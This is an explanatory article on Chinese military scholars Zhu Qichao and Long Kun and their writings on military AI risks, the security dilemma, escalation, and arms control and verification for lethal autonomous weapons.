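# Zhu Qichao and Long Kun on governing the risks of military AI

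## Who are Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, and what have they written?

Zhu Qichao (朱启超) and Long Kun (龙坤) are Chinese scholars from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Since 2017 they have published, together and with colleagues, on how algorithms change warfare, the dangers of military AI, and arms control for weapons that choose their own targets.

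Zhu is a senior figure who runs a think tank. Long was a student when he wrote much of the work below. His co-author on arms control was Xu Nengwu (徐能武), not Zhu.

### The university and the two careers

NUDT is in Changsha, in south-central China, and answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. It began as a military engineering academy in Harbin in 1953 and took its present name in 1978. Its engineers helped build Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. In 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organizations. In 2017 NUDT absorbed five other military colleges, including one for international relations, so it employs people who study strategy as well as people who build military computers.

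Both men have worked at NUDT's National Defense Science and Technology Strategy Research Think Tank (国防科技战略研究智库). Its work includes *The development status of U.S. military artificial intelligence technology* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), in which other members reviewed American strategy, project spending and research output and concluded that the United States still has a relative lead in top-tier and original results.

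In June 2017 the state-owned newspaper China Daily published Zhu's *AI and the next revolution in military defense* and introduced him as professor and director of the university's Center for National Security and Strategic Studies. In 2019 he headed an institute for national security and military strategy in NUDT's College of Advanced Interdisciplinary Studies and was also a researcher at the think tank, according to the author note to *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How Autonomous Weapons Will Transform Future War"), a book review by Zhu and Long (2019). Zhu signed *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025) as the think tank's director, his latest known post.

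Long was far more junior. The 2019 author note lists him as a master's student in the College of Liberal Arts and Sciences and a trainee researcher at the think tank. In 2020 he signed an article as a doctoral student and still a trainee researcher. His career after that is harder to trace. Searches for Zhu in Chinese may also turn up a marketing lecturer at Central South University with exactly the same name, whose papers on consumer behavior are unrelated to this subject.

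### The terms they use

Arms control means agreements between states on which weapons they may build, hold or use. The weapons at issue here are mostly lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack people without human intervention. States dispute the exact definition, which would determine the weapons a treaty covers.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly in *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), the Chinese version of a paper on its views. The definition covers any weapon that is autonomous in its "critical functions", meaning that it can search for, identify, track and select a target, and then use force against it, without human intervention. The ICRC accepts that this includes some weapons already in service and sees that as an advantage, because lawyers can examine real weapons to work out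 which new ones would cause problems. Some others prefer a narrow definition that covers only the most worrying systems. Long and Xu recommend the ICRC's definition in their 2020 article.

Another way to sort these weapons is by what the human does. Zhu and Long take their scale from Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst whose book they translated. It rests on the "OODA loop", a US Air Force officer's model of combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting:

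- With a human *in* the loop, the machine does part of the task, then stops and waits for permission. Precision-guided weapons are the example.
- With a human *on* the loop, the machine can run the whole cycle while a person watches and can intervene, as with the Aegis combat system on American warships.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the machine completes the cycle alone. Scharre's example is the Harpy drone.

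The review defines autonomous weapons inconsistently. It first says they can independently search for a target, decide to attack it and attack it, but then lists semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only with permission, as a class of autonomous weapon. This is harmless in a book review, but in a treaty it would leave states arguing over whether the rules covered ordinary guided missiles.

The main forum for such arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. In *Stepping back from the brink*, the political scientist Frank Sauer calls it the "epicentre" of the global debate on autonomy in weapons. CCW states met informally on the subject from 2014 to 2016, and since 2017 they have held formal talks through a subsidiary body, the Group of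 Governmental Experts (GGE). In November 2019 they renewed the talks and, Sauer notes, gave the group its first mandate to produce a specific outcome.

Much of the worry about LAWS stems from an older idea in international relations, the security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe and respond, and all of them end up less secure, even if nobody wanted a fight. Zhu and Long report Scharre's version, in which governments race to build autonomous weapons because each fears that another will have them first. The race is unusually hard to contain because AI is largely software, which anyone can copy and send across a border in moments.

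Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's own term for building AI into the armed forces, the stage after mechanization (engines and armor) and informatization (computers and networks). Hsieh (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, a study in a Taiwanese air force journal, explains that the PLA places intelligentized war fifth in a sequence that begins with blades and firearms. He judged that the PLA was then at an early stage, still watching, exploring and testing. Zhu and Long are warning about military AI from inside an organization whose leader wants to adopt it faster. Qi (2026), writing from Peking University in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, says that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly stressed the need to speed up intelligentization.

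### The writings

Zhu's June 2017 essay followed a match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Zhu uses the match to ask how AI will affect defense. He mostly lists dangers, from hacked weapons to the difficulty of deciding who is to blame when a machine kills the wrong people. He ends by calling for dialogue and for international law on AI weapons.

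Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language site, published a longer version of the same text as *How AI Will Kickstart a National Defense Revolution*. In that version, Zhu writes that command and control always tops "the Chinese military's agenda", and that many states, "including China", are trying to upgrade their defenses with AI. The China Daily version has only "the military agenda" in the first sentence and leaves China out of the second, so its warning about AI and war hardly mentions the author's own military. Zhu or an editor may have made the cuts.

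Later in 2017, Long and Zhu published a Chinese article in 国防科技 (*National Defense Technology*) on algorithmic warfare, meaning warfare in which better algorithms for sensing, deciding and striking are a main source of advantage. The same journal also published the think tank's 2024 study of the US military.

Zhu and Long next worked together on a Chinese translation of Scharre's *Army of None*, which they and Wang Shu (王姝) published in 2019 with World Affairs Press in Beijing. Scharre had fought in Afghanistan as an Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. In their admiring review, Zhu and Long, both PLA academics, credit Scharre with looking, to some degree, beyond the American point of view to the fate of humanity.

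The fifteen-page review is Zhu and Long's fullest joint statement available free online. Much of it summarizes Scharre's book, so readers need to distinguish his views from theirs. For example, Scharre rejects the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that killing by machine violates human dignity. He replies that no law or tradition has ever guaranteed soldiers a dignified death, and that being killed by a person with a machine gun isn't dignified either. Zhu and Long relay this without open dissent and call his treatment of ethics the best part of the book.

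Zhu and Long take a firmer position on the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and avoid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They judge that AI, as of 2019, could hardly meet these principles. A machine struggles to tell fighters from civilians when police and insurgents are mixed in among them, and it cannot weigh a military gain against the deaths of bystanders. The third principle barely applies to autonomy, because it concerns how a weapon injures people rather than how it makes decisions. Zhu and Long leave open whether better technology could meet the principles or whether autonomous weapons need their own. They firmly oppose giving machines full power over life and death, which in their metaphor would let war slip the reins of the law.

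The review also sets out Scharre's theory of why arms control succeeds or fails. He looked at past attempts and found that three things mattered: how horrible people thought the weapon was, how useful soldiers thought it was, and whether the parties could cooperate. LAWS do badly on this test because states cannot agree on a definition, nobody yet knows how the weapons will behave in war, and every government wants to protect its own interests in a new field. Most of the pressure for a ban also comes from campaign groups, whereas great powers led most of the bans that worked.

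Zhu and Long end their review with criticisms. They say Scharre predicts that autonomous weapons will strengthen the great powers first and weaker states later, as the technology spreads, but never analyzes how this would happen. They also say he offers four options for arms control (a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, a code of conduct, and a general principle that preserves human judgment) without developing any of them in depth. Their political objections are that he labels Syria and Iraq "rogue states", uses the Japanese name for the Diaoyu islands, which China claims, and describes China as heading toward a high-tech surveillance state. They attribute these choices to American bias.

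The review's footnote on the state of the CCW talks cites an article that Xu and Long had published earlier in 2019. Long and Xu published another in 2020, on arms control for LAWS, and these two articles contain most of the detailed work on the subject. In 2021 Long wrote with a different co-author, Li, about the opportunities and challenges that AI brings to military security.

Zhu's 2025 article is much broader, covering intelligence analysis, decision support, border monitoring and infrastructure protection, mostly with American examples. He returns to algorithmic warfare and calls an advantage in algorithms the new strategic high ground, after air and sea superiority. He mentions control of military AI in part of one sentence, as a matter for the United Nations. In 2017 he wrote mainly about what could go wrong, but by 2025 he was writing mainly about what China stands to gain and treating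 risk as something to manage along the way.

| Year | Authors | Where | Subject | Language and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Zhu | China Daily | AI's effects on defense | English, full text |
| 2017 | Zhu | Sixth Tone | Longer version of the same essay | English, full text |
| 2017 | Long and Zhu | 国防科技, no. 6 | Algorithmic warfare | Chinese |
| 2019 | Zhu, Wang and Long (translators) | World Affairs Press | Scharre's *Army of None* | Chinese book; English original |
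| 2019 | Xu and Long | 国际安全研究, no. 5 | The CCW debate on LAWS | Chinese |
| 2019 | Zhu and Long | 中国国际战略评论, second issue | Review of *Army of None* | Chinese, full text |
| 2020 | Long and Xu | 国际展望, no. 2 | Arms control for LAWS | Chinese |
| 2021 | Li and Long | Journal article | AI and military security | Chinese |
| 2025 | Zhu | *Frontiers* (academic edition of *People's Forum*), no. 9 | AI across national security | Chinese; full unofficial English translation |

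### What such writing is evidence of

These works are published arguments by military academics, not government policy or military doctrine (the principles a command issues to govern how its forces fight). Zhu's post gives his views some weight among PLA researchers, but a journal article doesn't bind anyone in the chain of command.

Foreign analysts rely on such texts because better evidence is scarce. Jacob Stokes (2024), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described China's military applications of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy". RAND (2026), an American research institute, gathered more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties, and read them alongside officers' public statements and media reports to judge where the PLA's AI program was heading. A pattern across that many authors can support a claim about the institution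 in a way that two authors' articles cannot, however good they are.

A small body of work can show how informed people inside the system frame a problem and what worries them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used Chinese defense scholars in this way in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. In that report, the scholars see AI as a chance to catch up with the US military or overtake it, yet many of them fear that the PLA is still behind. Such admissions are probably better evidence of belief than boasts would be, though a scholar who warns that the PLA lags may also want a bigger research budget.

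It is unclear how freely Zhu and Long write. Zhu opens his 2025 article with a Communist Party resolution and a quotation from Xi, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the rest is convention rather than his own view. The European Leadership Network (2023), a security think tank, addresses this problem by comparing the positions of Chinese officials and Chinese experts and looking for differences. By this method, Zhu and Long's agreement with the official line is weak evidence of what they believe, since scholars at a PLA university have every reason to stay close to it. A departure from that line, or a proposal more specific than anything the government has put forward, is stronger evidence.

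## How do they think military AI makes states less secure?

Zhu and Long's worry begins with the military value of algorithms, which gives states a reason to race for them. Zhu credits the term "algorithmic warfare" to the United States. In April 2017, according to Harvard's Belfer Center (2025), the Pentagon set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to speed up its use of big data and machine learning. China published a national AI plan that July, and Long and Zhu's article on algorithmic warfare came out later that year.

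In his 2025 article, Zhu says that algorithms have gone from being mere tools to being a new type of weapon system, so he ranks an advantage in algorithms alongside control of the air and the sea. He quotes without comment the chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells such software, who compared fighting with advanced algorithms to using tactical nuclear weapons against conventional ones.

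The comparison with air superiority is flawed because both sides in a war can usually tell who controls the air, but neither can easily tell whose algorithms are better.

### The algorithmic security dilemma

"Algorithmic security dilemma" (算法安全困境) is a convenient name for the result, but it may not be Zhu and Long's. Searches in Chinese and English found no text by either man that uses it, though such searches can miss articles, perhaps including the one from 2017. The argument has five steps, and their writings contain only some of them.

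1. *Military value draws states in.* Zhu's 2025 article is full of this. He describes major countries stepping up their work on AI for national security, and most of his examples are American.

2. *Rivals cannot see what an algorithm can do.* A satellite can count missiles or tanks, but a software update may change what a drone can do without changing how it looks. The University of Cincinnati's ALPHA program, which beat experienced pilots in simulated air combat, could run on a $35 computer. Zhu doesn't make this point in his 2017 or 2025 article. He writes about opacity, but he means that people cannot explain the decisions of their own systems.

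3. *Each side assumes the worst.* This is the fear behind Scharre's arms race, which Zhu and Long relay in their 2019 review. In 2017 Zhu also warned of wars that begin with a state's miscalculation.

4. *Armies cut testing short.* This step is Scharre's. In *Killer Apps*, Scharre (2019) argues that the real danger is the belief in a race, which pushes states to rush unsafe AI into use, and that falling behind matters less. Zhu's two articles do not include it.

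5. *Armies hand decisions to machines.* Zhu writes in 2025 that AI systems have become "decision-making subjects" in some settings, such as blocking cyberattacks or moving troops. He presents this mostly as progress.

A rival that sees the other side automating then has a reason to do the same, and the cycle starts again. Zhu himself mainly describes the first and last steps. He presents both largely as positive developments and leaves readers to infer much of what connects them.

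### What a one-minute strike does to the other side

Zhu reports that four AI systems, called Rainmaker, Prometheus, Firestorm and Shot, helped link sensors to weapons in the US military's Project Convergence exercises. They cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. Zhu treats this as an improvement in decision support and doesn't discuss the opponent. The following illustration includes the opponent and uses invented numbers.

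Suppose a country has some missile launchers, and its commander needs ten minutes to check an alarm and approve a response. If an enemy strike takes three hours, the commander can check twice and still move the launchers, but if it takes one minute, the launchers will be destroyed before the commander can approve anything. The country could instead let a machine fire back as soon as the alarm sounds, but then a false alarm could start a war.

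Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss from responding too late to a real attack, and *W* the loss from a war that the machine starts by mistake. Waiting for a human has an expected loss of *pL*, and responding automatically has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*. Automation is therefore better only if *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *L*). If a mistaken war is ten times as bad as losing the launchers in a real attack, the commander should automate only when an alarm is more than about 91 percent likely to be real. The threshold falls to 50 percent if the two are equally bad.

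In peacetime most alarms are presumably false, so requiring human approval is clearly the better choice. In a crisis both sides expect an attack, so *p* rises and automatic response starts to look sensible just when a mistake would be most dangerous. Instead of automating its response, the country can reduce *L* by hiding, dispersing or hardening its launchers, so that it can survive a first strike and take its time deciding what to do.

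Distance also limits the problem. Even a missile that averages two kilometers a second needs more than eight minutes to fly 1,000 kilometers. One-minute strikes are possible only at short range, so the time pressure is greatest for troops near the front and lower for nuclear forces deep inside a large country.

### Dangers with other causes

Zhu describes several further dangers, some of which would exist even without a rival. One is that nobody can fully explain the output of a deep neural network, the layered type of model behind most modern AI. He wrote in 2025 that this can hide systematic bias and that the problem gets worse as algorithms get more complex.

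He also warns that several AI systems adapting to one another may behave in ways nobody predicted. He gives no military example, but two navies might each program their patrol drones to respond to a close approach by moving closer. Each navy could test its own drones thoroughly and still miss how the two sides' drones would interact, because it cannot test them against the other side's software.

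Zhu's 2017 essay deals more with accidents and sabotage. Malware could take over or damage a system, which might then kill innocent people. He adds that hackers using AI could break into the control systems for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists could exploit both AI and its weaknesses. He cites no real incident of either kind.

In a 2025 article, Zhu argues that AI widens the gap between strong and weak states, and that countries dependent on foreign technology become more vulnerable. But software that is easy to copy should help weaker states catch up, and Zhu doesn't explain how the two effects fit together. He and Long found much the same omission in Scharre's book. Zhu's article does contain part of an answer, because he calls computing power the foundation of national power, and chips and data centers are much harder to copy than code.

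In the 2025 article, Zhu also describes an "algorithmic governance paradox", in which AI makes security decisions more precise but its opacity could break the usual ways of holding officials to account. Unlike the security dilemma, this problem arises within one government, so even a country with no enemies would have it. In 2017 he gave the example of a humanitarian disaster caused by drones, for which the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer or the commander might be blamed.

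Both problems can occur in the same crisis. If an autonomous aircraft fires on a foreign ship by mistake and its owners cannot work out why, they will struggle to convince the other government that nobody ordered the attack.

### The escalation argument in China

Many Chinese defense scholars also fear that such an incident could escalate. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war. Most of the authors worked for the PLA or in China's defense industry. Almost every paper that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control.

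They thought military AI would speed up operations and might lead commanders to delegate decisions to machines. They also thought that complex systems, including those connecting leaders to their nuclear forces, might behave unexpectedly, and that fighting in cyberspace could spread. Some feared that countries would deploy AI before testing it properly, the fourth step of the dilemma, and that a malfunction would then set off an uncontrolled escalation.

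Bresnick quotes unnamed experts at NUDT, Zhu and Long's university, who expect large-scale military AI to "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Many people at NUDT write about strategy, so the quotation shows that some experts there make this argument, but it cannot be attributed to Zhu or Long.

The Chinese AI scholars in Bresnick's review doubt the view, found in older Chinese writing on crises, that Beijing can control escalation and even benefit from it. Bresnick cautions that their articles are not official guidance, and in 2024 he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach. Beijing's habits in a crisis make the danger worse, because the time machines save is no help if officials won't talk to the other side. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, Chinese officials did not take calls from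 the US defense secretary.

### How much of this is specific to AI?

Much of the argument would apply equally to other weapons. It draws on the security dilemma, which the American political scientist John Herz described in 1950. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, applies Herz's account to the United States and China, which have no authority above them to restrain either side. Xiao's evidence is largely about export controls, technology alliances and general mistrust, and hardly depends on how AI works.

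AI mostly makes the familiar problem harder to manage. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, judges that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists mechanisms that worry analysts, including machine miscalculation, accidents, speed, and the loss of chances for a person to stop an escalation. Accidents and miscalculation have always been part of war. A more distinctive problem is that an army may not know how its own AI weapon will behave, so it could not reassure a rival even if it wanted to.

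"Security dilemma" is also probably the wrong name for the US-Chinese contest. Qi argues that it is "not simply" a security dilemma, because both countries hope to use AI to change things in their favor, not only to preserve what they have. Two states that are merely afraid can reassure each other by showing restraint, but a state that wants to get ahead may treat the other's restraint as an opportunity.

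Zhu's 2025 article fits Qi's description better than it fits Herz's. In a security dilemma, fear on both sides causes the harm, and neither side need have bad intentions. Zhu, however, blames "certain major powers" for using AI to keep their hegemony. He also calls AI a chance for China to overtake others, so both sides in his account want an advantage.

The best evidence for the dilemma is a study of what Chinese experts believed about American military AI. For *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 58 articles that PLA officers, defense engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. These experts tended to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans feared a Soviet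 lead in missiles. The Chinese experts often used the supposed American lead to justify more spending on AI weapons. This comes close to directly showing the third step, in which a state assumes the worst and acts on it.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 and finds the same anxiety. There was little Chinese interest in the subject until 2015, but it grew quickly after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and after AlphaGo's victories. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that an army that falls behind in intelligentization may never catch up, because in war it may not have time. The study describes a similar anxiety in Washington, where talk of China winning the AI race helped motivate restrictions on chip exports.

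These surveys have limits. All 140 articles had both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, which favors enthusiasts. The surveys record what people wrote and don't show which weapons a government bought as a result. The evidence for the later steps is even thinner. Neither Zhu nor Bresnick describes a real crisis that AI started or made worse. Xiao quotes the researcher Sisson's admission that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is.

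### The case that AI leaves nuclear stability intact

Some Chinese scholars reject the view that military AI makes states less secure. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Effect of AI on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance") that AI makes war between great powers less likely. They describe AI as an "enabler" (赋能器) that improves existing forces in battles and campaigns but does not act directly at the strategic level.

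They begin with conventional war, in which China and the United States can each destroy the other's key military assets, such as command centers, air bases, large radars and aircraft carriers. AI gives both sides cheaper and better ways to attack these targets, such as drone swarms. But it cannot do the targets' jobs, because a long-range radar, for example, still needs a big antenna and a lot of power. Each side can therefore hurt the other more, so Jia and Wang conclude that deterrence gets stronger.

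This half of their argument is weak. Mutual nuclear deterrence is stable because the weapons survive a first strike and can be used to retaliate. In Jia and Wang's account, the nodes do not survive such a strike, and a force that loses them can no longer fight effectively. If a first strike cripples the enemy and may prevent retaliation, each side has a strong reason to go first in a crisis. Jia and Wang suggest that future swarms might survive and retaliate, including against civilian infrastructure, but they admit this is a long-term possibility.

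Their nuclear argument is much better. To threaten a country's ability to retaliate, an attacker would have to find its nuclear weapons, destroy them, and shoot down any it missed. AI can only process signals that a sensor has picked up, and the defender can use decoys. Drones with conventional warheads cannot break hardened silos. They would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels, and underwater drones are too few to track every submarine. Drones are too slow to catch missiles in the middle and final parts of their flight.

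So retaliation remains reliable, and no great power gains by striking first. Jia and Wang add that a country with survivable weapons doesn't need to fire before incoming missiles land, which is called launching on warning. In the illustration above, this corresponds to a small *L*, which removes most of the pressure to automate.

In 2020 they described AI as a kind of statistics, good at tasks with clear rules such as Go and image recognition. That description is badly out of date. The nuclear argument has held up better because it depends mainly on range, speed and the limits of sensors. It is weakest on what governments believe. Qi warns that a weaker state that merely doubts its weapons would survive could face a choice between using them and losing them. The experts in CSET's 2020 study already had such doubts, and a reduced ability to retaliate was among their most common worries.

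Jia and Wang accept that conventional and nuclear forces can become entangled. They give the example of American underwater drones hunting Chinese attack submarines. China might think the drones were hunting its nuclear-armed submarines and respond with force, and the United States might then see that response as a provocation.

Other Chinese authors take the opposite view. Huang Zhong (2020) says in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* ("Intelligent Weapons: A New Driver of International Power Struggles") that intelligent weapons worsen the security dilemma and make a new arms race unavoidable. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of America's AI Armaments on China-US Strategic Stability") that American military AI makes a preemptive nuclear strike more likely and could set off an arms race. They want China to promote global rules and work with the United States. They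 also want it to greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces, a recommendation that would give American planners who read it another reason to speed up their own buildup.

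## What rules and confidence-building measures do they propose?

Long and Xu make the most detailed proposals, in their 2020 article on arms control for LAWS. The suggestions in Zhu's 2025 article are much briefer. Long and Xu start with the obstacles to arms control, one of which undermines their own plan.

### Why LAWS are hard to control

One obstacle is the lack of an agreed definition of LAWS, though states have made some progress since 2020. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining them. The countries may still interpret the text differently. The full title of EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) ends with the question "Consensus Without Agreement?"

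Great powers are also unwilling to limit themselves, largely because autonomous weapons offer military advantages. Such a weapon can react faster than a remote pilot, keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, and spare its owner's soldiers. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. A month later, the United States asked for five more years of UN talks on optional guidelines.

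The remaining obstacles are more technical. Nobody can tell an autonomous drone from a remotely controlled one by looking. If an autonomous drone kills unlawfully, blame is hard to assign because criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who deployed it in good faith may have had neither. Verification is difficult because the software is easy to copy and often has civilian uses.

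Xu and Long's 2019 article separates what states had agreed on in the CCW from what they still disputed. In November 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They still disagreed about how to define LAWS, how much human control was necessary and whether new law was needed. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a treaty, France and Germany preferred a political declaration, and the United States and Russia saw no need for new rules.

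### How much must a person decide?

Long and Xu take their scheme of autonomy from Scharre, who asks three separate questions about a machine:

- *What task does it perform?* A missile may steer itself and still hit only the target that a person chose.
- *What does the human do?* This is the scale of human in, on or out of the loop.
- *How complex is the machine?* Simple devices just react, more advanced ones follow rules, and the most complex pursue a goal in ways that their users may not foresee.

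"Fully autonomous" could mean that a weapon has no human supervisor or that its software is very sophisticated, and a treaty would have to specify which. A weapon can meet one of these conditions without the other. A land mine kills without anyone's approval, though its mechanism is very simple, while a targeting program may be extremely complex and still require a person to approve each strike.

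Long and Xu's minimum standard is that people must decide whether a use of force is lawful and whether to take a life. The standard doesn't depend on how advanced the technology is, so even a machine that recognized soldiers perfectly would not be allowed to make either decision.

The standard is less clear about when a person must decide and how much they must know. For example, a captain who switches on a ship's automatic guns before a missile attack has approved a type of target without approving each specific target.

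An operator may also approve particular targets without really judging them. Suppose, for illustration, that a system proposes a target every 20 seconds and a proper check takes two minutes. One operator can then check only one target in six. If the operator approves the other five without checking them, the system has in effect chosen most of the targets, even though a human formally authorized every strike.

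### The laws of war

Long and Xu apply five parts of the laws of war to LAWS. Each would demand something different of a machine or its users:

- *Distinction* takes more than a camera that can detect a rifle, because farmers carry rifles too.
- *Proportionality* has no formula for converting civilian harm into military gain, and the value of a bridge may change within an hour as the battle moves.
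- *Precautions* include checking the target and calling off an attack if the facts change. Once a weapon has lost its radio link, nobody can call it off.
- *Protection of those out of combat* covers people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A machine would have to recognize a raised hand, or a soldier crawling away from his weapon.
- *The Martens Clause*, which dates from 1899, covers cases that no treaty addresses. People then remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

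A machine might one day pass tests based on the first four, at least in simple settings, but there is no such test for the Martens Clause. It is mainly used to rebut the argument that a weapon must be legal because no treaty mentions it, and states disagree about how much it forbids by itself.

Long and Xu would treat weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at objects. The rules above give good reasons for this. A person can stop being a lawful target in a second by dropping a rifle, but an incoming missile cannot surrender, and a defensive gun is unlikely to confuse it with a civilian.

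The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, proposed a similar limit in November 2026, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The words "in practice" matter because a drone built to hunt trucks also kills drivers, some of them civilians, and a rule based only on the intended target would not cover those deaths.

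Türk would also ban systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. That test depends partly on how the machine works, so it could rule out a weapon even if a person supervises it.

### Long and Xu's plan

The plan has four main mechanisms. Better weapons reviews would need the least diplomacy. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but each government examines its own weapons, usually in private. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. AI makes reviews harder because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after it has passed. For reviews to be useful, states would have to repeat them after every major update.

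Long and Xu also want a new protocol on LAWS added to the CCW, which already has five protocols, including one on blinding lasers. The new protocol would give states more specific duties than the general ones in the guiding principles.

The plan also includes a supervised ban, limited to fully autonomous lethal weapons. Armies could keep weapons that a person approves or monitors. Great powers would find such a narrow ban easier to accept, but it is also easy to get around. A drone monitored by a person becomes fully autonomous when that person walks away or the enemy jams the link, even though the drone itself hasn't changed.

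The last mechanism combines binding verification with responsibility along the chain of command. If the law holds particular officers responsible for the weapons they deploy, they cannot simply blame the software. To be fair to those officers, the law would also need to cover the people who tested and approved the weapons, since an officer in the field may have no way to discover a hidden flaw.

Long and Xu also propose a UN center on AI. The General Assembly took a partial step in this direction in 2025 when it set up a scientific panel on AI, but it limited the panel to non-military uses, and Long and Xu are concerned with military ones.

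They also suggest banning autonomous nuclear weapons first. This is probably their most practical idea. Few states have nuclear weapons, a mistake would be catastrophic, and a country whose forces can survive a first strike gains little by letting a machine decide to retaliate. In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement, and they did not agree on any way to verify it.

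Even this ban would need a careful definition. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to travel long distances. If a person orders the launch and the drone then finds its own way to a city, it navigates autonomously, but a person made the decision to attack. A ban on uncrewed nuclear weapons would therefore cover Poseidon, but a ban on machines that decide to use nuclear weapons would not.

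### The verification problem

Long and Xu argue that verification fails because software can be copied and has both civilian and military uses, but they still call for binding verification. They don't explain how to resolve this contradiction.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a treaty bans a type of missile and a state hides 100 of them in a stock of 1,000. Inspectors who examine 20 missiles at random have roughly a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of missing all the banned ones, so they will catch the state about 88 percent of the time.

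If the treaty instead bans a type of drone software, the owner can load a permitted version before the inspectors arrive and restore the banned one after they leave. The inspectors could examine all 1,000 drones without finding the banned software.

Limits on military AI are hard to verify more because software is easy to copy than because it also has civilian uses. Many chemicals have both civilian and military uses, yet inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit civilian factories and check what they produce. Chemicals take up space and leave traces, and a factory needs time to make more, but a state can hide software on a memory card and install it on a thousand drones.

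Inspectors might do better by examining what a weapon did. An army could keep a tamper-proof record of each attack, including the sensor images, who approved it and when. It could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each record, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents. After a suspicious strike, investigators could ask for the original record and check it against the fingerprint.

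This would help assign blame as well as check compliance, but only after an attack, and only if the state handed over the record. It would do little to stop a government from storing banned software for a future war.

States could instead accept a ban without inspections, like the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which they have mostly kept to. But armies had little need for lasers designed to blind people. The temptation that Long and Xu describe is much stronger for LAWS, and stronger still for a state that suspects its rival of cheating.

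Weapons reviews and responsibility for commanders, the parts of Zhu and Long's plan that governments can carry out at home, are more workable than the ban. A government benefits from both even if its rivals cheat, because it avoids fielding weapons it cannot control.

### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures require less of states than a ban does. Long and Xu mainly suggest making weapons reviews more transparent. A government could publish its review procedure, say who can stop a weapon from entering service, and explain when an update triggers a new review, all without revealing any code. This would address other states' fear that it is rushing untested weapons into service. They would still have to trust that its army follows the published procedure, and they would learn little about what the weapons can do.

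Zhu makes a vaguer proposal in his 2025 article. He calls for a "tiered and classified trust system for technical cooperation" and for "buffer zones" to manage risk, built through dialogue between China and the United States and between China and the European Union. He also recommends deeper technical security cooperation through the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, both of which include China.

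Under the trust system, China would presumably share more with partners it trusts more. Zhu does not say what the tiers are, what each would allow or how a country could move up. If close partners get cooperation and rivals get only dialogue, the system would build the least confidence with rivals, where a crisis would be most dangerous. Zhu is also writing about AI security in general, so neither idea is specifically a military measure.

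A "buffer zone" could still be useful if the two sides filled in the details. The Soviet Union and the United States did something similar in their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other. Governments could extend such rules to uncrewed vessels, for example by agreeing on a minimum distance, a signal that identifies a vessel as autonomous, and a contact who can call it back. Each navy could check the distance by observation, without inspecting the other's software. Such rules would suit two navies whose patrol drones react to each other in ways that neither has tested.

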